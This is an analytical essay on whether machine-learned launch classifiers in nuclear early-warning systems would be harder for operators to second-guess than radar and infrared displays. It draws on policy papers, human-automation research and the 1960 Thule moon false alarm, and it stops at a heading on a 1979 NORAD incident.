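# Are machine-learned warnings harder to question than sensor displays? The dispute in nuclear early warning

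## How a sensor signal becomes a warning

A nuclear early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for missile attack. These systems sometimes raise false alarms, and several times, most famously in the Soviet Union in 1983, the people on duty rejected one. Some analysts argue that they could do so because they were reasoning from a sensor display, a screen that shows measurements or lightly processed data, such as a radar track or an infrared image, and leaves the conclusion to a person. Machine learning could replace this display with the output of a learned classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories (launch, no launch) by a rule fitted to examples instead of written by engineers. A classifier can reduce many inputs to one score. The question is whether operators would find such a score harder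 to second-guess, which means judging whether a particular machine output is right before acting on it, and rejecting it if it seems wrong.

### From launch to report

The American system is the best documented, so this section follows a missile that Russia fires from a silo at the United States. The flight lasts about half an hour. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for a regional missile, a hypersonic weapon or a missile from a submarine. The time each step takes depends on the missile and on geography, so any figure for a single step is rough.

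The first sign of a missile launch is the heat of the rocket's plume, which stands out in the infrared. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) would probably detect it before any other sensor, within a minute or so of ignition. The engines of a large missile burn for only three to five minutes, and the coasting warhead is far dimmer. At this step an operator can in principle look at a bright point moving over the Earth, with a place, a time and a heading. Even this display shows processed data. Hays notes that the Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s already used automatic recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter, so software had sorted the heat sources before anyone looked at them.

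Computers then join successive detections into a track. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes how software uses the track to calculate a trajectory, a predicted point of impact and the time left, and compares the data with preset thresholds. A large enough heat signature or a ballistic path automatically sets off an alert. The operator sees a line on a map with a category next to it. The operator can still check whether the line starts at a known missile field and heads towards a likely target. The category shows only that a number passed a limit somebody chose beforehand.

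Radars detect the missile later, because a radar beam travels in a nearly straight line and the missile must first climb above the horizon. A radar on the ground can detect an object at height *h* out to a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, so a missile 500 km up comes into view from about 2,500 km away. A missile launched from deep inside Russia may not come into view until about ten minutes into its flight. The radars covering the polar routes are at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Operators there get echoes with a range, a speed and a direction, and can count objects. These echoes, too, have already been processed by computer. The original radars at these sites, which the United States built between 1957 and 1967, relied on automatic signal processing because unaided people could not sort the cluttered returns.

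Dual phenomenology is the American term for confirming an attack warning by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Its value depends on the sensors' errors being independent. For example, sunlight glinting off high cloud can fool an infrared sensor but does not affect a radar. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false sign of a launch in a given hour. If the two err independently, the chance that both do so in the same hour is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If a single fault can produce both false signs, such as a fault in a computer that handles both feeds, the chance can rise towards one in a thousand.

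Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat, but it is unclear how strictly this rule is applied. Hays writes that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the President. Both can be true if the rule covers the formal warning but not the first telephone calls. If a nearby submarine launches the missile, there may be little time to wait for a second sensor.

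A warning centre assesses the sensor data. For North America, this is NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado. Software called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) combines the sensor feeds and characterises the threat automatically, while other tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to estimate whether an alert is genuine. Commanders and their staff see the results on maps and dashboards, which Saltini and colleagues say let them monitor several streams of information at a glance. People can also make a plausibility check at this stage, comparing the warning with what they know of physics, the equipment, the adversary and the political situation. They can consider questions that sensors can't answer, such as whether there is a crisis and whether anyone would start a war with that many missiles.

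The alert travels over secure channels to command posts such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a series of conferences begins. The early ones assess the warning data. As the evidence of an attack strengthens, a missile attack conference coordinates the response, and a final conference oversees the transmission of any orders. The President, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the nuclear commanders join by secure line and follow a script. If radar confirmation came ten minutes into a half-hour flight, assessment, briefing, decision and orders all have to fit into the remaining twenty minutes. Leaders presumably rely on what the warning centre tells them and have no time to study tracks. They were receiving a conclusion rather than the underlying data long before anyone proposed machine learning. The dispute is about the smaller group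 at the sensor sites and in the warning centres who could still look at the data.

### Where in the chain a classifier would sit

Researchers who study how people work with machines have a standard way to describe how much of such a chain a machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may automate one stage heavily and leave another to people.

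In the warning chain, satellites and radars acquire the information. Filtering, tracking, threshold alerts and the ITW/AA assessment are part of analysis. Choosing a response is selecting a decision, and launching is acting. These boundaries are not exact, since an alert that automatically summons people to a conference is already a small decision. Broadly, though, machines have acquired the information from the start and have done much of the analysis for half a century, while people have kept the remaining analysis, the choice of response and control of any launch.

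Public promises about artificial intelligence mostly concern the decisions that stay with people. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) but thinks it overshadows a harder problem, which is false confidence in the information on which leaders decide. A learned classifier for missile launches would sit in the analysis stage and break no such promise, since a person would still decide. But the operator would be judging a program instead of reading a track. Parasuraman and colleagues make the same point about automation in general, that it changes what people do and does not merely take work off them.

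### Data, rules and sources

A radar screen and a machine-learned launch score differ in three ways, and people easily mistake an argument about one difference for an argument about another.

An operator may get data, such as a track, or a verdict, such as "Attack, high confidence." A track has a starting point, a speed and a direction, any of which can look wrong to someone who knows how missiles behave. One screen can show both data and a verdict. For example, if a map shows a track with an alert category beside it, an operator who doubts the category can check the track.

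The rule that turns data into a verdict can be written by an engineer or learned through training. A hand-written rule might raise an alert if the heat exceeds a set level and the path is ballistic. Someone who knows the rule can work out why the alert came and how narrowly the signal passed the threshold. A learned rule consists of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. In deep learning, which stacks many layers of such calculations, nobody can read the reason for an output from the numbers. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They discuss this preference under the heading of deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. But a trained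 network whose numbers are frozen can also be deterministic and still give no readable reason for its output, so determinism doesn't quite separate transparent systems from opaque ones.

A fused score is one number or category computed from several sensors or sources. Fusion can catch things that no single sensor shows, but it can also hide a disagreement that an operator would want to know about, such as when the satellites registered a launch and the radars found nothing. Hays seems to have this risk in mind when he asks that fusion software filter out decoys, atmospheric effects and induced false alarms while preserving the corroborated indications of independent sensors. Fusion can also give the operator a picture instead of a score. Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD's Pathfinder tool, which they list among uses of machine learning, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial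 and government sensors into one operating picture.

The combinations look like this:

| What reaches the operator | Data or verdict | Rule | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared image or radar track | Data, after filtering | Hand-written | Single |
| Threshold alert from one sensor | Verdict | Hand-written | Single |
| ITW/AA threat assessment | Verdict | Hand-written, as far as is public | Fused |
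| Pathfinder's operating picture | Mostly data | Learned, at least in part | Fused |
| Launch score from a learned classifier | Verdict | Learned | Fused |

If operators did worse with a learned launch score than with a radar track, it would be unclear whether the cause was the learning, the fusion of sensor data, or the fact that the score is shown without the data. Comparing the learned score with an ITW/AA assessment is a fairer test of whether machine learning itself makes a warning harder to question, because the two probably differ only in where the rule came from. The cause also matters for design. A designer can show the data beside a bare verdict, or list what each sensor contributed to a fused score, but neither change makes a learned rule readable.

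### Why an operator may not see the reasons

An output is opaque when its user cannot see what it is based on or why it came out as it did. Opacity can come from secrecy, from the user's lack of training, or from a model too complex for anyone to follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these three sources in 2016 for algorithms in general, and the distinction fits nuclear warning well.

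The US instructions for certifying systems for nuclear command and control are classified, as Hays points out, and so is much else about how the systems work. This secrecy mainly keeps information from outside analysts. It may also keep it from operators, if they lack clearance for the details of a sensor or the limits that trigger an alert, and a hand-written rule they cannot see would then be as opaque to them as a neural network.

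Lack of training has the same effect. An officer who has never learned how the sensor processes its signals cannot make much use of the documentation during a shift, even when it is available. Machine learning probably makes this worse for a while, because few officers have a background in it.

Neither a security clearance nor a training course removes the opacity that comes from complexity, since even the engineers who trained a large network cannot follow it step by step. Shanahan expects trouble especially where several advanced models work together, since such combinations may produce "opaque and surprising results". Explanation tools, which show a user some reason for a model's output, are meant to address this kind of opacity. A hand-written program can also become too complex for anyone to understand once many engineers have added to it over decades. Unlike a learned system, though,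 it has parts that somebody once understood. A patient investigator can go back to those parts after an incident, but this helps rather less during the few minutes of an alarm.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Shanahan defines it more broadly, as a tendency to over-trust machines, particularly in a crisis marked by time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress. The narrower definition is more useful here because an experimenter can observe whether someone looked at the evidence. It also separates automation bias from opacity, since an operator can fail to look at a full radar display or refuse to believe a score shown without any supporting data.

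### What is publicly known about machine learning in nuclear warning

The public statements of 2025 and early 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

On 26 March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate in written testimony that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. Because the promise covers "informing" a decision, it applies to the analysis stage, which includes warning. But it does not specify what the person in the loop will be able to see, so someone who receives a single number and confirms it would meet the requirement.

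The testimony also suggests that adoption was at an early stage. Cotton said that the command needed data scientists with expertise in AI, and he spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This part of the testimony deals largely with cybersecurity, but he had told a conference in 2024 that an overwhelming flow of sensor data was one reason AI was needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

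In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues judged it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI was already being integrated into nuclear command and control. They expect it mainly in strategic warning and decision support, where software would combine data from many sensors to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They acknowledge that much of the subject is classified and that they are inferring from public documents. Some of these inferences are weakly supported. They point out that OpenAI has an arrangement with three US nuclear weapons laboratories for cleared researchers to test its reasoning models, and that Anthropic has worked with the government to evaluate how its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model performs, and what risks it poses, in the nuclear domain. But those laboratories do weapons science and do not run the warning network, and testing a language model there is very different from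 using a classifier to process infrared satellite data. Strategic Command's own statements are better evidence, but only of what it intends to do.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or its formal decision procedures. He quotes Cotton's testimony in the same article, so he evidently did not count it as such evidence, although the words "will use" suggest otherwise. His claim covers only direct integration. He considers indirect integration "all but certain", through adjacent systems such as intelligence and surveillance sensors, conventional weapons and the networks that connect them. He also thinks AI is likely to enter the nuclear systems themselves over the next decade. Indirect integration may make warnings harder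 to question because, as he warns, nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the picture in front of them, and they cannot question a classifier they don't know exists.

Part of the disagreement is only about what the word AI covers. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based software as AI, and by that definition AI has been part of nuclear warning for decades. They write that early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a missile's launch and trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. This describes the hand-written, threshold-driven chain above, and it is compatible with Shanahan's statement if he means newer, learned systems. They also trace a change in official language. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon referred to new technologies for information display and data analysis without mentioning AI, but Strategic Command explicitly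 named AI in its 2025 statement.

Congress set a loose limit in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires positive human action. Hays, who quotes the statement, still described AI-driven fusion of radar and satellite data as a plan in January 2026. The software would assign tracking among the sensors, separate warheads from decoys more reliably and reduce false alarms. How the Pentagon would certify it is an open question. SBIRS went through a formal process meant to ensure that it performs exactly as intended, without adding ambiguity or error to the chain of command. Many of the newer satellites that may feed the warning network have no such certification. Hays asks how much weight their data should carry, and how anyone could give the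 same assurance once learned tools combine the data.

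## The case that a machine-learned score is harder to question

An operator needs a reason to reject one alarm and not the others. The operator can find one in a radar track, but can find almost nothing to fault in a bare score from a learned classifier. Operators who see only the score may be trusting or suspicious by temperament, but they will trust or suspect every alarm about equally. The argument therefore concerns discrimination, meaning how well a person tells right machine outputs from wrong ones, rather than how readily they accept outputs in general.

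### Who makes the argument

The argument seldom appears in one piece. Its holders tend to supply parts of it, and they want different things from governments.

Alice Saltini, who also co-wrote the primer on nuclear command and control, puts most weight on opacity. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), she writes that it "complicates the verification of AI-generated predictions in critical decision-making scenarios", particularly when time is short. She wants a firm distinction between the rule-based software that nuclear forces have used since the Cold War and deep learning models. Her description of opacity relies on large language models with billions or trillions of learned numbers. A launch classifier could be far smaller, but small networks are usually opaque too, so this part of her argument still applies. Her examples of chatbots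 inventing facts apply less readily. In a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, she called on the nuclear-weapon states to agree swiftly on a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models. She does not oppose every use, and expects the most benefit where the task is narrow and other systems back up the AI.

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that a neural network will be wrong and that operators "do not have sufficient time or information to challenge that decision". Someone reading a radar track could also lack time, so only the lack of information comes from replacing the track with a verdict. One of her examples is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were in the loop. Patriot ran on conventional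 software, so the example shows that people can fail to stop an automated error even without a neural network. Messmer also thinks that AI in early warning could give leaders more time and so lower the risk of war.

In a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh calls older, rule-based AI "predictable and transparent" because its operations follow directly from rules that developers set. In a 2025 SIPRI paper, he and Jules Palayer warn that opaque recommendations from a newer decision-support system "can bias a decision-maker towards acting". Their warning supports the argument only by analogy, because they are writing about non-nuclear military systems that could push a crisis towards nuclear use, and because a recommendation to act differs from a report that a missile is in the air.

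Anthony Aguirre makes the strongest claim, in a preparatory workshop paper published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). He directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and paid for the workshop. If an AI system claims that an adversary has launched a nuclear weapon, he writes, "it may prove unlikely that human agents would oppose this conclusion". His reasons are mostly automation bias and short flight times, which would also apply to an old threshold alarm. He adds in a footnote that people sometimes distrust automation and underuse it. Participants in the same workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, though they seem to have had rule-based data fusion in mind.

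The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying expects people to doubt such systems, whereas Aguirre expects people to believe them. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lu thinks a lack of transparency in systems such as nuclear control adds to doubts about their decisions in an emergency. Aguirre and Lu disagree about which way people will lean, but both could be right that people will struggle to tell true alarms from false ones. People who cannot check an output have no good way to do so, whether they believe too much or too little.

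Jack Higgins, then a policy intern, makes a milder version of this case in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (2025), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. He worries that AI warning systems might "draw false conclusions that appear accurate", but he would still use them if leaders can always check the conclusions against independent sources and the warning system works without AI. He also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. This helps only if their errors are independent. Algorithms that all learned what an attack looks like from similar simulations could make the same mistake.

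Shanahan doubts that anyone will have time in a real crisis to question how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He therefore wants officials to ask these questions beforehand, in studies and adversarial exercises, and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

Little direct observation supports these expert judgements. One small piece of evidence comes from a European Leadership Network workshop in which groups played through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted inputs. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report that some participants trusted the model too much, while others complained that "we didn't know what it was optimising for". Participants tended to embrace the AI's output when it matched their own views and dismiss it when it did not. People who have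 no other basis for judging an output might well behave like this. But the simulation was an early prototype, and the players were making high-level decisions, not watching sensors.

### What a bare score removes from four plausibility checks

Suppose a launch warning consists of the words "attack, 0.91" and nothing else. What the operator loses differs from one plausibility check to another.

An operator who sees an infrared track can check it against the physics of missile flight. An intercontinental missile must reach roughly 7 km per second in the three to five minutes that its engines burn, so its average acceleration has to be between 2.4 and 4 times that of gravity. A hot spot that has not moved after four minutes is more likely a fire or a reflection, and a track that implies 50 times gravity points to a computing error. A machine-learned score does not include a speed or duration,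 so an operator who sees only the score cannot make the same check, although the classifier may have used both, perhaps better than a person could.

An operator can also check whether the pattern of an attack makes sense. A country trying to disarm its enemy needs to hit hundreds of targets almost at once, so a handful of missiles from one field would be a strange way to start. Messmer gives this as one reason why the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved the 1983 alarm. A score of 0.91 alone doesn't show whether there are five missiles or five hundred. A designer could display the number and origin of the missiles beside the score, which would restore much of this check. But the operator still wouldn't know whether the classifier had already lowered the score because there were so few missiles.

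Dual phenomenology checks a warning by whether separate sensors agree. When only the satellites have registered a launch, an operator with separate feeds can ask whether the radars should have detected it by now. The lack of a radar detection counts strongly against a launch only after the missile should have risen above the radars' horizon. A fused score can look the same whether strong signals conflict or weak ones agree.

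Equipment faults often show in the data as a frozen picture, a value that repeats exactly or a feed that stops. When a feed stops, the software has to fill in the missing values, and a classifier computes a score from the substitutes just as it would from real measurements. Of the checks operators make, looking for equipment faults is probably the one least impaired when they see only a score, because much of it happens away from the screen. Operators can telephone the radar site, ask whether anyone is running a test, or remember that the satellite had problems last week.

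All four losses come from withholding the data and fusing the sources, and they would be the same if an engineer had written the formula that produced the 0.91. The part of the argument specific to machine learning is about the kind of mistakes a learned classifier makes.

### A worked example: hidden disagreement and double counting

Some invented numbers show how a fused score can mislead even when the arithmetic inside it is correct. They use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

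odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of infrared evidence × strength of radar evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Multiplying the strengths assumes that the two sensors err independently.

Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any signal arrives. An infrared detection multiplies them by 200. If the radars should have detected the missile by now and have not, the missing detection multiplies the odds by 0.05. If they do detect it, the factor is 20.

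| What the operator takes into account | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Infrared detection | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Infrared detection, radar silent | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Infrared detection, radar confirms | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Infrared detection, radar confirmation counted twice | 80 to 1 | 99% |

When radar detects nothing, the correct probability of attack is about 1 per cent. But if engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, a common way to handle rare events, its output assumes even prior odds unless someone corrects for this. The evidence multiplies those odds by 200 × 0.05 = 10, giving odds of 10 to 1, which the screen shows as 0.91. An operator who reads this as a 91 per cent chance of attack overestimates the probability by a factor of about 90.

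Telling the operator about the assumed odds would correct this error, but the score would still hide the disagreement between the sensors. A weak infrared signal with a factor of 5 and a weak radar signal with a factor of 2 also give a combined factor of 10 and a score of 0.91. If the model is right about both sensors, the probability is 1 per cent in either case, so the difference matters only when the operator knows something that the model does not. If the radar is down for repairs, its silence is not evidence either way, and the probability goes back up to 17 per cent. If sunlight is known to be causing false infrared readings that week, the infrared factor might fall from 200 to 10, which would lower the probability to about 1 in 2,000. The operator can make these corrections only if the two readings are shown separately.

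Double counting is harder to notice, because it can happen when an operator rightly seeks a second source. Suppose the radars do confirm the launch, and the classifier uses the correct starting odds and shows 0.80. The operator telephones the radar site, and the crew say they see the launch too. An operator who does not know that the score already includes their radar data may treat the report as new evidence. Multiplying the odds by 20 again raises them from 4 to 1 to 80 to 1, or about 99 per cent. Similarly, an operator who counts the absence of a radar detection twice may dismiss a real attack.

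Fusing more sources creates more ways to make this mistake. If the classifier already uses intelligence on the adversary's readiness, an operator who treats the adversary's alert as further evidence counts it twice. Someone further up the chain may count it again by adding an intelligence report that draws on the same data. Listing the classifier's inputs on the screen would prevent much of this, and it doesn't require understanding how the network works internally.

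### Why a learned classifier's mistakes are hard to recognise

People often take a high score to mean that the case is clear. With a learned classifier, that can be badly wrong when the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training examples.

A toy classifier with one input shows how an unfamiliar reading can score higher than an ordinary missile. The input, *x*, is the brightness of a heat source. In the training data, background sources had a brightness of about 1 and missiles about 3, so training places the boundary at 2. The classifier converts the distance from that boundary into the probability of a missile with the standard formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−3(*x* − 2))). A typical missile, at *x* = 3, scores 0.95. A reading of 10 is far outside the training data and might come from a refinery explosion or a broken detector, yet its score differs from 1 by less than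 one part in ten billion. This happens because the formula measures distance from the boundary and ignores whether the training data contained anything similar.

Large networks have far more complicated boundaries, but they can fail in a similar way. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but image-recognition networks labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. In 2019 Hein and colleagues proved that for a common type of network, scaling up almost any input without limit drives the confidence towards 100 per cent. Real sensor signals have limited strength, so the proof shows a tendency but does not predict how a network would respond to a particular signal.

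These demonstrations are old, and researchers have since developed methods to flag unfamiliar inputs. One is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Such methods help most with the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone thought to test. Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson still raised the problem in 2025, writing in a preparatory paper for the Federation of American Scientists workshop that AI systems often struggle when conditions differ from those in training. At a February 2026 roundtable described in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), several participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks, unexpectedly poor at others, and sensitive to context. They were talking about AI in general and gave no error rates for missile warning.

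A hand-written threshold also fails on unfamiliar inputs. An alarm that goes off above a certain brightness will go off for the refinery too. But an operator who knows the rule knows in advance that anything bright enough can trip it, whereas nobody can describe a large network's decision boundary in one sentence.

Scarce data make the problem worse. Messmer points out that there have been few nuclear crises from which a model could learn, as do Su and colleagues. The shortage matters less if the classifier only has to recognise missiles, because engineers can train it on decades of recordings of missile tests and space launches. To train it to recognise an attack, they would have to simulate examples, because no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another. The classifier would then learn the engineers' assumptions about how a war begins. There are also few examples of the unusual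 causes of false alarms, since many of them happen only once.

An adversary can also create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by one of the group's fellows, applies the idea to early warning. Attackers might tamper with the training data or feed in altered signals, and the opacity of large models could let the damage spread unnoticed. An attacker would normally want the classifier to miss real missiles, but a third party might want a false alarm, and an adversary might provoke many false alarms so that operators stop believing the system.

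Decoys can fool radars and people, but a network can also be fooled by a signal that looks ordinary to a person. This is perhaps the best reason to keep the sensor data on the screen. People and networks tend to fail on different inputs, so a person who can look for a missile in the infrared image, instead of seeing only the score, provides a fairly independent check on the network.

Operators might learn from experience where a classifier goes wrong, even if they never learn why. Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). Participants recruited online inspected imaginary products on a production line, with an AI advising whether each one was defective. They could accept the advice or override it, and accepting wrong advice cost several times what accepting right advice earned. In some versions, the experimenters made the AI fail on a simple combination of features,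 such as one colour with one shape. In others, the combination was more complicated or the AI failed on it only some of the time. Participants learned when to override the AI, but they did so better when the errors followed a simple, consistent pattern, and worse when the products had more features to keep track of.

A network that fuses radar, infrared and intelligence data has many features and probably no simple pattern of errors, so these results suggest that its operators would struggle to learn when it is wrong. They would also get much less practice than Bansal's participants, who made many decisions in a short time and found out after each one whether the advice had been right. Warning crews get regular feedback on ordinary events such as fires and test launches, which might teach them how the classifier handles everyday clutter. But the error that matters most is a serious false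 alarm, and a crew member may go a whole career without seeing one.

### Would a more accurate system need less questioning?

People who expect machine learning to improve early warning can accept all of this and reply that a system that is rarely wrong needs little questioning. Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, gives grounds for this reply in a preparatory paper for the 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable. He points out that American warning is already highly automated. AI could speed up the assessment by comparing new signals with records of earlier launches, and could quickly add intelligence on the adversary's readiness or patrols. He concedes that an AI might raise a false alarm but considers the risk "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated assessment.

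The reply has force because safety depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the share that operators fail to catch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old system produces ten serious false alarms per decade and operators catch 99 per cent of them, so that on average 0.1 per decade gets through. A new system produces 0.1 per decade, but it is so opaque that operators catch only half of them. An average of 0.05 per decade then gets through, which makes the new system safer. Even if operators caught none, the average would be 0.1, the same as with the old system.

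But the result depends heavily on the hundredfold improvement. If the new system is only ten times better, it produces one false alarm per decade and half of them get through, which is five times as many as before. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives reason to doubt a very large gain. It suggests that advances in AI might add only incremental improvements to an already advanced warning system. Long gives no error rates for either system, so his comparison rests on relevant experience rather than measurement.

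The reply works well for common errors, because engineers could measure any improvement. Fires, gas flares and sunlit clouds are frequent, so a few months of data would show whether a learned classifier handles them better than the old software.

It works much less well for events that happen decades apart. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. So after *T* years without a false alarm, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 3/*T* per year. After 50 such years, they could not rule out a rate of one every 17 years. To show that the rate is below one per century, they would need 300 years without a false alarm.

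Engineers could replay fifty years of recordings through a new classifier in a few days, but this would test it only against the unusual events that happened in those years, and the test would show little if the classifier had learned from the same recordings. Overall accuracy is no guide either, because a program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every year since 1945.

Nobody can measure the rarest errors of the existing system either, so that difficulty alone doesn't favour it. But decades of use have exposed some of its strange failures, which engineers could then correct, and a new classifier lacks that history. If the classifier removes the ordinary false alarms, most of those that remain will be strange ones, with which its operators have the least experience.

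In a companion paper of 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made an AI more accurate could even make the human-AI team perform worse, because it introduced errors where users had learned to trust the advice. Participants in the 2026 roundtable similarly wanted evaluators to test the whole team, not only the model. This is more feasible than measuring how often false alarms occur, because organisers can include as many invented false alarms in an exercise as they like, including strange ones, and count how many the crew reject.

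## The case that Cold War warnings were just as opaque

The historical record gives some reason to doubt a premise of the case against learned classifiers, that older systems gave operators something to reason from. In the best-known false alarms, computers had usually turned the signals into a conclusion before anyone had to judge them, in the form of an alarm level, a missile count or a reliability grade. On this reading, people rejected the conclusion because they knew from elsewhere that the equipment was new, that other sensors had detected nothing, or that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. An operator looking at a machine-learned score would know such things too, so a classifier would deprive them of less than its critics fear.

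This case is an interpretation of the record more than any one author's thesis, although Long's remark that American warning is already highly automated comes close to it.

Even when a warning comes without reasons, someone may be able to show it is false by checking the sensor data on another screen. Such a case would support the people who want to keep the data. So for each alarm, it matters what data the warning was based on and whether anyone checked them.

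### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960 the moon rose in front of an American radar station at Thule (now Pituffik) in Greenland and set off an attack alarm at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. The station had been working for less than a week.

In popular accounts, the system reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, repeats the figure without giving a source. Two official accounts of the alarm do not mention it. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the US Air Defense Command, describes an "alarm level five", the highest at the time. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, mentions only a potential missile threat. Somebody may later have turned level five into a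 percentage. The official accounts give no reason to think that anyone at NORAD saw "99.9" on a screen, and without that number the alarm looks much less like a forerunner of the machine-learned score.

The alarm level was based on radar echoes. Thule's search radars sent out two flat fans of beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one 7 degrees above it. A computer could use an object's position, course and speed as it rose through the fans to estimate its path and roughly where it would land. The moon entered the lower fan first and the upper one about twenty minutes later. At a distance of 2,500 km, the fans are about 150 km apart in height, and a missile climbing at 3 km per second would cover that in under a minute. The radar data therefore contained a clear sign that the object was not a missile, although neither historian reports that anyone used it.

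The distance was wrong too. A radar measures distance by timing the echo, and an echo from the edge of Thule's range, about 4,600 km away, returns in 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, and the equipment probably matched the echo to a recent one, which would have made the moon appear to be within missile range. An engineer studying the raw echoes might have worked this out, but someone reading a computed distance off a screen could not have, even though most people would call such a screen a display of data.

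Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. Wainstein gives the same account and adds that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also treated it as false. The staff could notice that the predictions were missing because the system was supposed to produce several results. A warning that consisted only of the words "level five" would have concealed this. The next batch of false alarms at the radar stations could be recognized in a similar way. Passing vehicles and maintenance equipment caused spurious reports, but in only one radar fan, and Ray says that these caused no undue action at NORAD either.

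The system was also less automatic than the popular story suggests. NORAD (1961) dates fully automatic operation at Thule to 31 January 1961, almost four months after the alarm. When the next station, in Alaska, reached its own early stage of operation, staff read warnings out of the computer and passed them on by voice or teletype, and people in Colorado entered them by hand. Thule probably worked in much the same way in October 1960. There was evidently more to the signals than a number, because Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that someone got Brainerd Holmes, who had run the radar project, out of bed and described them to him by telephone.

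Other details vary widely. A newspaper clipping in the CIA's files, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, reports that the false signal showed a single missile. A CBS television re-creation, described in Time's *Actuals*, showed more than a hundred objects on NORAD's screens. Wright notes that some accounts describe the staff calmly checking the system and others describe a sense of panic. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, on the popular history site Today I Found Out, credits Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, with reasoning that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike while their own leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Neither Ray nor Wainstein mentions this, though it would be a good example of political judgement overruling a machine.

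### The exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

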